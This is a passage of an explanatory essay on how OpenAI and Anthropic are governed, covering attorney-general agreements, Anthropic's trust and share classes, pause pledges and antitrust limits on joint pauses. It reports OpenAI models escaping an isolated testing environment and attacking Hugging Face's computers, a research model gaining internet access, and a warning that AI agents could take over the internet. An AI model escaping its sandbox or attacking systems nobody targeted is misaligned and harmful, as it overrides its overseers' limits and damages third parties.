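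Some directors have other interests. According to the report card, the chair, Bret Taylor, runs the software company Sierra, an OpenAI partner, and Altman and D'Angelo owned shares in the chipmaker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. Not For Private Gain notes that Vélez's and Vince's banks are significant customers. These interests don't prove that any decision was improper, but they make the requirement for a majority of independent directors less reassuring, because the company's board decides who counts as independent.

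The attorneys general take a more optimistic view. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta argued that the concessions would ensure OpenAI used charitable assets for their intended purpose and put safety first. Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". The lawyer Tyler Whitmer, who had campaigned against the original plan, told 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* that the agreements give the attorneys general "additional hooks". Before 2025, an attorney general would have had to persuade a court that the directors had breached a general duty to the mission, but now the state can point to a specific promise OpenAI signed. Senior managers must also be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, so his staff can ask questions without waiting for a scandal.

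The first year gives some support to both views. The agreements required the OpenAI Foundation to have a second director with no seat on the company's board by late October 2026. On September 9, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI and later worked on AI safety for the US government. He also joined the safety committee. The report card dismisses this as the bare minimum. That is fair as to the number of directors, but a board that wanted to avoid trouble would have had reason not to choose him. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked people to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

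The committee has used at least some of its power. Kolter testified in the Musk trial that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain called this encouraging but noted that the public does not know which models were involved, or why. Briefly delaying a product costs OpenAI much less than canceling it would.

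In summer 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated testing environment and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that the test did not need to stop. After the models crashed an internal server, OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on July 7. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible for the attack. These decisions concerned safety and security, over which the nonprofit had kept full authority.

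The committee can only stop something it knows about, and it is not publicly known whether it heard about the earlier warnings. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, though it had hired people to give away money. California's agreement entitles the nonprofit to the staff and resources it "reasonably requires", which is much harder to check than whether it has appointed a second director by a certain date.

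Some critics also say that OpenAI has removed safety from its mission. Ebrahim, in *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, noticed that the word "safely" was gone from the mission statement in the nonprofit's tax filing for 2024. But the agreements refer to the mission in its certificate of incorporation. Delaware described that mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI. The change may reveal something about OpenAI's priorities, but it did not release the directors from their duty.

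Bonta has shown he is willing to sue. His office subpoenaed OpenAI in late September 2026 and sued the company in November. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports his claim that inadequate safeguards led to the attack on Hugging Face. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that he also accuses OpenAI of deceptive claims about safety. A state could make similar accusations against a company with no charity above it. The question more specific to OpenAI is whether its directors considered only the mission when they let the testing continue. To answer it, a court would need evidence of what they knew at the time.

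## Anthropic's trust and its stock market listing, 2021 to today

California's attorney general has special authority over OpenAI because a charity controls the company. Anthropic has never had a controlling charity. Its founders, who left OpenAI in 2020, relied instead on a trust that would choose most of the company's directors. When they took Anthropic public in November 2026, they kept the trust but also gave themselves a majority of the ordinary shareholder vote.

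### The trust's design

Anthropic's first investment documents, in 2021, included an early version of the trust called the "Long-Term Benefit Committee". The committee was not due to choose a director until 2023, so the company and its legal advisers used the time to look for weaknesses in the plan. The committee became the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic.

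Anthropic explained its reasoning in 2023. Shareholders elect directors, can dismiss or sue them, and often pay them in shares, so directors have good reason to put shareholders first, even when a product might harm people who have never dealt with the company. The law on public benefit corporations (PBCs) lets directors weigh that harm but gives them no incentive to do so. Anthropic hoped that directors chosen by the trust would have that incentive.

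The trust's power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years regardless. The founders wanted a gradual start so that they could correct mistakes while the company was young.

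Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. One of them, Paul Christiano, has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

Anthropic must also tell the trust in advance about certain major decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives two examples, transferring a sufficiently capable AI model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The trustees cannot veto these decisions, but the notice gives them time to talk to or replace the directors they chose.

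Anthropic called the trust an experiment and made it possible to change. The trustees could agree on changes with the board or with the other stockholders. Under a "failsafe", a large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained seats, because by then the company would have more experience and more would be at stake. Anthropic did not publish the percentages. Fried and Reiter think mission guardians should be subject to this power of stockholders to overrule them.

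Outsiders who looked for the failsafe in Anthropic's charter could not find it. Before the listing, the charter allowed the trust's special share to become ordinary stock only if the trust agreed. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, an earlier reading of the charter, had found the same rule and called it crazy. As loops points out, the override therefore had to be in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic kept private. On October 22, 2026, four days before Anthropic published its plans for the listing, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. For three years, the trust looked permanent because the public could read the charter but not the agreement that allowed the trust to be removed.

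### Filling the seats

The trust was slow to use its power. It chose its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024, although the original plan was to do so in 2023. It added Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings a year later and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, in February 2026. The trust seems to have been entitled to a majority of the board by the end of 2024, so for more than a year it left at least one seat unused.

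On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, to the company's board. The board had grown to seven members by then, and the trust had chosen four of them, a majority, within the four years that Anthropic had promised.

The trust's majority lasted less than seven weeks. Kreps resigned in May, and loops reports that the trust had still not replaced him in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. No one had taken the majority from the trust, which could have restored it by appointing one director. Volunteers at ICANN likewise left their power unused, on a larger scale, when they let reviews lapse that they had a right to demand.

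### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26, describes its capital structure as "novel". There are five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
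| F | A company belonging to the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is president and chairs the board, hold two of those seats.

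In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the new Class F was meant to help insulate the founders from shareholder pressure, and that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before. The company asked its existing shareholders to approve the change in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The founders could not have controlled a public company with their own shares. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders*, put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2 percent, and the October filing implies slightly less.

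The seven founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote, so any four of them can control it. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) names the other five as Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not one of the seven.

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that if most of the founders cannot agree, Class F votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. If the founders are deadlocked over a proposal and 70 percent of the public's votes go against it, 70 percent of the Class F votes do too, and the proposal fails. Investors have real power over general matters only when the founders are divided.

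Class F lapses if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their joint company for 90 days. Five of them would have to leave first, which could take decades. Unlike a presidential term limit, this limit has no fixed date and depends on the founders' choices and health. Control could also narrow before it ends. If only three founders were left, two of them could presumably direct 50.1 percent of the vote.

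After Class F is gone, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Many companies once used staggered terms to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer cannot replace the whole board in one election. The trust would still choose most of the directors, because its share does not expire.

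### Who can overrule the trust now

The 2023 failsafe let a supermajority of stockholders change the trust. Under the new structure, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, according to Mowshowitz's close reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). This is the most important function of the employees' Class E shares, which carry no vote on ordinary matters such as the election of directors. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described them as tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues.

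Outside investors can probably no longer remove the trust by themselves. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders, and the largest business partners have no general voting rights. Gioino had warned that Wall Street could veto the safety mission, and that danger is now much smaller.

But the trust is supposed to restrain the people who run Anthropic, and they now hold half of the power to overrule it. Members of British building societies were in a similar position when they could vote to remove a limit and keep the proceeds. Anthropic's arrangement is stronger because its employees must also consent. Many employees joined because they worried about dangerous AI, and they might refuse to weaken the trust. They also tend to own shares in the company, though, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023.

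If the trust's share ever disappeared, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose, as KSL reports. However, they would no longer answer to anyone whose job was to protect that purpose.

### A dispute over a new model

Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model. The founders want to release it, but all four directors chosen by the trust think it is too dangerous. The dispute could go through five steps:

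| Step | Who prevails |
|---|---|
| Managers prepare to release the model | The founders, unless the board steps in |
| The board votes | The trust's directors, by four to three, if all four seats are full and nobody changes sides |
| The founders call a shareholder vote | The trust's directors, because shareholders cannot remove them |
| The founders ask the trustees to replace the four directors | The trust's directors, unless the trustees change their minds |
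| The founders try to overrule the trust | The founders, if enough employees support them |

At the first step, the trustees cannot act directly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They can only advise the company and choose its directors. The directors would probably hear about the danger in time, because Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee.

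The trust's side is weakest at the second step, because it needs all four of its directors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each has an 80 percent chance of resisting pressure from the founders and decides independently. The chance that all four resist is only 41 percent, or 66 percent if each has a 90 percent chance. In practice directors talk to one another, so they are more likely to all resist or all give in. An empty seat would be worse for the trust, because the pre-listing rule would have let Dario Amodei break a three-to-three tie in his own favor.

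If the four directors hold firm, the board can order Amodei to withhold the model and dismiss him if he refuses. A shareholder vote would not help the founders much, because the three directors whom shareholders elect already agree with them, and under Delaware law shareholders generally cannot order a board to release a product. As directors of a PBC, the four would also be fairly safe from lawsuits.

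So the founders' 50.1 percent does not settle this dispute, and they would have to seek the employees' support. They could do so formally, through the vote to overrule the trust, or informally, by threatening to resign and take much of the staff with them. OpenAI's directors had the legal power they needed in 2023 and still lost to that kind of threat. Anthropic's trustees would have a better chance if they explained the danger clearly, which OpenAI's directors never did.

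The outcome is different if the founders want to hold back a model and the trust's four directors want to sell it. The directors could then outvote the founders and even replace the chief executive. Class F protects the founders from investors but not from the trust.

A merger or a change to the charter normally requires approval from the board and then from the shareholders, so the trust's directors can refuse at the first stage and the founders at the second. Even a buyer offering a very high price for Anthropic would have to persuade directors chosen by people with no financial stake in it. This limits the founders, who could otherwise sell the company with their own votes.

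### The money raised and the bills to come

On November 18, Anthropic priced its shares at $83 (Anthropic, 2026), which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026). Two days later it completed the sale of 1.127 billion shares, about 6 percent of the company, for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of stock privately. Existing shareholders received about $2 billion of the combined total, and Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees.

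Anthropic needs the money because it orders computing power long before it uses it. It has committed to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure, and $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year after September 30, 2026. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion at an annual rate. Even if Anthropic had no other expenses, a year's revenue at that rate would fall slightly short of the $70.7 billion due.

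Anthropic also had $131 billion in cash before the listing, according to Mowshowitz, which makes about $248 billion with the new money. That covers a little over a quarter of the commitments. The rest must come from future customers, lenders or investors, all of whom will want rapid growth. Holding back a model would reduce revenue without reducing what Anthropic owes for computers it has already ordered. In the formula G < pL + R, these commitments raise G, the gain from breaking a limit, just when the trust might want to use its power.

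Anthropic's strategy adds to the pressure. Mowshowitz says the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that the company believes it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Many people who worry about losing control of AI consider this the most dangerous thing a developer can do, so a trust that took the danger seriously might have to oppose the plan that investors have just paid for.

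Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic's computers, held 14.6 percent and 13.4 percent of its stock after the listing, before counting the last shares sold to the public. Both hold Class N shares, which cannot vote on general matters. This protects Anthropic from their influence as shareholders but not as suppliers. Microsoft also had no vote at OpenAI in 2023 but had plenty of leverage. Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and Google cover when it can draw on promised financing, which deliveries unlock payments, and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Zinner notes that none of this shows a supplier has used its rights to pressure Anthropic.

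Google and AMD, a chipmaker, bought shares partly in place of financing they had already promised. Google had promised Anthropic another $20 billion under certain conditions. It paid $10 billion of that at the listing, leaving $10 billion still available. AMD paid $2.5 billion early in the same way. Anthropic therefore has $12.5 billion in cash that it would otherwise have had to ask for later, which makes it a little less dependent on these two suppliers, just as a king with tax revenue for life depended less on Parliament.

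### What the founders and the company promised to give away

Each of the seven founders has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake in Anthropic. When the company filed its plans, each owned about 240 million shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offer price. If all seven keep their pledges, they will give away shares worth about $112 billion at that price, and their combined ownership will fall from about 9 percent of the company to less than 2 percent.

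Giving away shares will not reduce the founders' control, because Class F does not depend on how many ordinary shares they own. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98 percent of their shares and still have a say in the controlling vote. Ernst Abbe also gave up wealth before control at Zeiss, but he transferred his shares within a few years. The founders' pledge is easier to delay or reinterpret than a completed transfer like his.

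The pledge may still affect how the founders behave. Suppose a risky product would add $1 billion to the value of one founder's shares. A founder who plans to keep 20 percent would personally gain $200 million. That is a weaker temptation but still a large one, and the founder might also want the other $800 million for causes they care about. The Internet Society's directors showed with the sale of .org that people can be tempted by money they will never keep.

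Anthropic has donated 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of its stock, to a Public Benefit Fund. At $83 a share, the fund is worth about $70 billion, almost as much as the Gates Foundation's endowment when that foundation announced its closing date. The fund can support nonprofits and advance Anthropic's mission in other ways, according to Bilanz. It limits how much of Anthropic's wealth goes to other investors, but because its shares generally have no votes, it gives nobody a new way to stop the company. By contrast, the OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent stake comes with the power to appoint directors.

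### Protection from investors

The best argument for Anthropic's structure is that investors would otherwise push the company to take risks whose harms would fall on the public. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Even if Twitter's directors had distrusted Musk, refusing such a high offer would have breached their duty to shareholders. Anthropic's directors could lawfully refuse such an offer, and shareholders could not replace most of them for doing so.

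Anthropic warned buyers that its decisions "may conflict with short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests", according to a draft of the filing seen by Reuters and quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Investors still bought the shares, at a price above the range the company had first suggested. Fried told Fortune in June that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify their agreement if its structure hurt its listing. After Anthropic's success, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that investors refuse to buy shares in a company with mission guardians.

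A less flattering explanation for the high price is that investors may have concluded the trust will never cost them much. The price alone doesn't show whether they accept the trust's limits or just don't expect anyone to enforce them.

Extra votes for founders are also common now. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This is some evidence against the view that founders with extra votes waste investors' money, though founders of unusually promising companies are better able to demand those votes. The returns don't show whether such founders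 treat the public better.

### Control by seven people

Class F is pure insulation, because it takes power away from investors and gives nobody else the power to stop the founders. The public may benefit from the founders' freedom, but that depends on the founders judging the dangers of AI well and continuing to care about the same things.

The founders argue that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have stayed together for more than five years, and some have known each other for over a decade. Sharing the vote among seven people also gives one person less power than Musk has at SpaceX or Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta, since Dario Amodei would have to persuade three colleagues. But the seven are close colleagues who left the same company together, and two of them are brother and sister, so they are likely to share blind spots.

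Because the trust elects most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq, where the company's shares trade, treats Anthropic as a "controlled company." Controlled companies do not need an independent committee to nominate directors, and Anthropic has used this exemption to put co-founder Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The committee also receives advance notice when the trustees plan to appoint a new trustee. Amodei cannot block the appointment, but she is one of the people the trust is supposed to watch, and she learns about it early enough to object.

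### Whether the trustees would stop a release

The trust adds people who can stop Anthropic, so it formally limits the company as well as insulating it. Whether it limits Anthropic in practice depends on the trustees and the directors they choose. The trust is not publicly known to have removed a director or blocked a decision, even when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development. At that time, the directors chosen by the trustees were not yet a majority of the board. The trustees may also have influenced decisions in private, as Ben & Jerry's directors did for two decades.

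Four of the five trustee positions were filled in October 2026. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health charity and is the only original trustee still serving. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Unlike Christiano, none of them made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

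That worry is reasonable, because trustees who cannot judge a technical danger for themselves may rely on what Anthropic's managers tell them. But the trustees' main job is to choose directors and support them under pressure, and people with established reputations elsewhere have less to lose by upsetting the company. Bernanke in particular has made unpopular decisions when a great deal of money was at stake. The directors the trustees have chosen are mostly business executives, though, and investors would probably have been happy with the same people.

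There is also no obvious outsider to step in if the trustees did nothing. Anthropic has no agreement comparable to the one OpenAI signed with California. Only its shareholders could sue over its public purpose, and they have little reason to object if the company puts profit ahead of that purpose.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps told the Associated Press (via ABC News) that "the real test emerges if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". The trust has been slow to fill its board seats, which is not encouraging, since appointing a director is a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a product. Four votes are needed to stop the founders, and anyone can check whether the trust keeps all four of its seats full.

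## Pause pledges, rivals and governments, 2018 to today

The rules of Anthropic's trust determine who can stop the company, but not when anyone should. OpenAI and Anthropic have each described circumstances in which they would stop work.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, according to Willison (2026). OpenAI worried that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race with no time for safety, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It left the details to individual agreements but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of what might trigger the promise.

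This trigger is very hard to apply. If a rival's managers privately thought they had a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years, OpenAI would have to learn of this estimate, believe it, and agree with the rival about what AGI means. The rival might exaggerate its chances to get OpenAI to stop competing and start helping, and OpenAI would have equally good reasons to be skeptical. OpenAI would also have to approve of the rival's values and accept that the rival was ahead, so it would never have to apply the clause while it was confident of winning.

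The clause is no longer just hypothetical. Karpf (September 2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race, and Anthropic has always presented itself as the safety-conscious developer. If OpenAI accepted both descriptions, the clause might soon require it to help Anthropic. OpenAI has shown no public sign that it sees such an obligation.

On April 26, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive published five new principles, which leave out the promise to step aside for a safer project (Altman, 2026, *Our principles*). Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside, and many people believe OpenAI deleted the promise that month. Altman expects "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further, but he doesn't say what would trigger them or offer to stop competing.

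But the new principles do not say that they replace the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in late June with the promise included. Deleting it would also have been awkward, because the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to publish the Charter, and the Delaware Department of Justice required it to use the Charter's principles in carrying out its mission. Both states identify the Charter by its web address, so OpenAI might argue that it can edit the text, but an attorney general could reasonably object.

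So the reports were wrong about the text, though they may have been right about the company's intentions. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stood by the promise and to describe how it was preparing to keep it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make biological weapons, and the safeguards each level would require. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment of its own models if one was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Eleven other companies later adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI.

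Anthropic's promise had an escape clause in a footnote. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was much broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without comparable protections, which could easily happen in a competitive industry. Many readers still thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

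On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, less responsible developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also said that the old policy had created a bad incentive. Anthropic itself decided whether a model had reached a dangerous level, and the more a pause would cost the company, the less others could rely on it to admit that one was due.

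| Subject | Old policy | Policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks Anthropic cannot reduce to an acceptable level | Pause development and deployment | No promise to pause |
| Safeguards already in place | Keep them, subject to the escape clause | Keep them whatever competitors do |
| Stopping governments from stealing a model's weights | Required at a higher capability level | A recommendation for the whole industry |
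| AI that speeds up AI research | Make a case that the risks are acceptable once AI can replace an entry-level researcher | Recommend that all developers make a strong case once AI can double the pace of progress |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | An overall risk report every three to six months, and a list of nonbinding safety goals |

The new policy also requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report if Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because it would add little to the risks other developers already create.

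Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have attracted far more attention than publishing a worrying report. A real pause might also have persuaded governments that the danger was serious. They feared other companies would weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. They also wrote that if Anthropic believed only regulation could solve the problem, it should have been campaigning harder for it.

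They eventually concluded that it was better for Anthropic to be honest than to leave in place a promise it would not keep. That is a reasonable defense of admitting the problem, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had to replace the pause with so little. The company could have promised a shorter pause or, as Williams and Freund suggest, required the board to approve every model above a certain capability level. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and its risk reports need outside review only in rare cases.

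### Whether restraint helps a less careful rival

Anthropic's main argument is old. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no developer could be confident the others would follow.

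A simple game shows the difficulty. A careful company and its rival each choose whether to pause or race. The numbers are invented and show how much each company values the outcome, with the careful company's value first:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Careful company pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Careful company races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The careful company does better by racing whether the rival pauses (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). The rival faces the same choice, so both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both paused. Being able to check on each other would help only if racing also carried a penalty greater than 1.

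The conclusion depends heavily on racing ahead alone being worth 4. Suppose it is worth only 2, because the winner would also have to live with whatever it built. Each company would then prefer to pause if it expected the other to pause. If q is the chance that the other company pauses, pausing is worth 3q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so pausing is better when q is more than one half. In this version, the companies mainly need a way to reassure each other. Anthropic is describing this second game when it says that it would probably pause if others verifiably did.

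Both versions leave out the public, which cares about the total risk, not who wins. Suppose a model from the careful company has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the rival's has a 10 percent chance, and racing doubles both figures because everyone is in a hurry. If the companies race and are equally likely to finish first, the risk is 15 percent. If the careful company pauses and the rival then takes its time, the risk is only 10 percent, even though the less careful company wins. But if a third company, as careless as the rival, keeps the rival hurrying, the risk rises to 20 percent. So the argument for staying in the race is stronger when there are many competitors and weaker when the careful company is the main reason its rivals are hurrying.

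Anthropic has increasingly been in that second position. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks the lead is worth having because competitors copy a leader's safety practices, but he says they also copy, to some extent, those of a company that is not leading. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic could therefore raise standards from second place without pushing everyone to go faster.

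The argument also assumes that the company making it is more careful than its rivals. Felstead notes that each developer may believe this about itself and conclude that it should keep going. They cannot all be right, so at least some would be racing because of a mistake.

### OpenAI's two pauses

The strongest version of the rivalry argument holds that no developer can afford to stop alone. OpenAI did so twice in 2026.

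In August OpenAI found that an unreleased model, Astra, was approaching what the company calls a "critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks. In its Preparedness Framework, a policy similar to Anthropic's, OpenAI had said it would stop further development of any model that reached this level. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI paused some training and testing. On August 18 it announced that it would add safeguards and rewrite the framework, and on August 28 it restarted its largest training run. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that the company had launched the model by September 11.

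Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model became this dangerous. By the restart, OpenAI had classified Astra as critical but had not yet updated the framework. The company was therefore choosing its safeguards while under pressure to continue. The complaint is fair, although the written policy probably made it harder to ignore the problem altogether.

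The second pause covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It followed an incident in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause lasted from September 20 to October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI later said it came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

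The longer an AI developer pauses, the faster it falls behind rivals that keep working. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has found that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a rival that worked through an 11-day pause would improve by about 6 percent on this measure. In six weeks it would improve by 27 percent, and in the six months requested in 2023 it would reach 2.8 times its starting level. Task length is only one measure of progress, but its growth may help explain why OpenAI could recover from an 11-day pause and might not recover from a six-month one.

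Both pauses also followed security problems that OpenAI had to fix anyway, at a time when its models' attack on Hugging Face had drawn public attention. OpenAI alone decided when to restart. The pauses were real precautions, taken at some expense, but they did not show that OpenAI would be willing to stop permanently.

### Proposals to slow down together

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, proposed a way around the problem in an essay on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds its own successor. The Institute wrote that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and that Anthropic expected to take part if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In Felstead's summary of the conditions, several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms and check that the others had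 stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. OpenAI's 2018 promise left most of these matters open.

In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers backed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Constantin lists among the calls that led up to OpenAI's later proposal. Amodei adapted the phrase for the title of his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. He thought a more capable group of AI agents, equally willing to attack targets nobody had given them, could be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

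Amodei proposed three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and has since begun working with such evaluators. The first step is probably the most useful part of the plan, because developers cannot rely on a promise to slow down unless someone inside each company can check whether it is being kept.

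OpenAI's chief executive hinted at a pact among rivals the same weekend, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026). A few days later, OpenAI said it had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026).

### The antitrust obstacle

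Such an agreement might be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they treat a few kinds as automatically illegal, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause is, at least in form, an agreement by competitors to stop developing and selling products.

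A court may not accept safety as a defense for the pause. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might treat AI differently because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not customers. But a company that guessed wrong could owe triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government did not.

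Felstead shows that the legal risk depends on how a pause is designed. He discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and informs the others, which stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but the companies have little reason to trust one another. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend than a direct agreement among the companies, but a court might still treat the contracts as such an agreement. A formal agreement with inspections and penalties is the most likely to hold but carries the most legal risk, because those terms also prove that the companies made an agreement.

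The simplest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at certain levels of capability, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have also asked for comments on new guidance about cooperation between competitors, and they could use it to explain when a safety agreement is acceptable.

Others distrust the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Karpf asks why the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic called for a slowdown while it was in the lead and about to sell shares to the public. A leader does gain if everyone agrees to keep their current positions. The danger can still be real, but this is a good reason for someone other than the leading companies to write the terms. Felstead, who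 wants a legal route to a joint pause, also opposes a general antitrust exemption.

### The proposals of November 30

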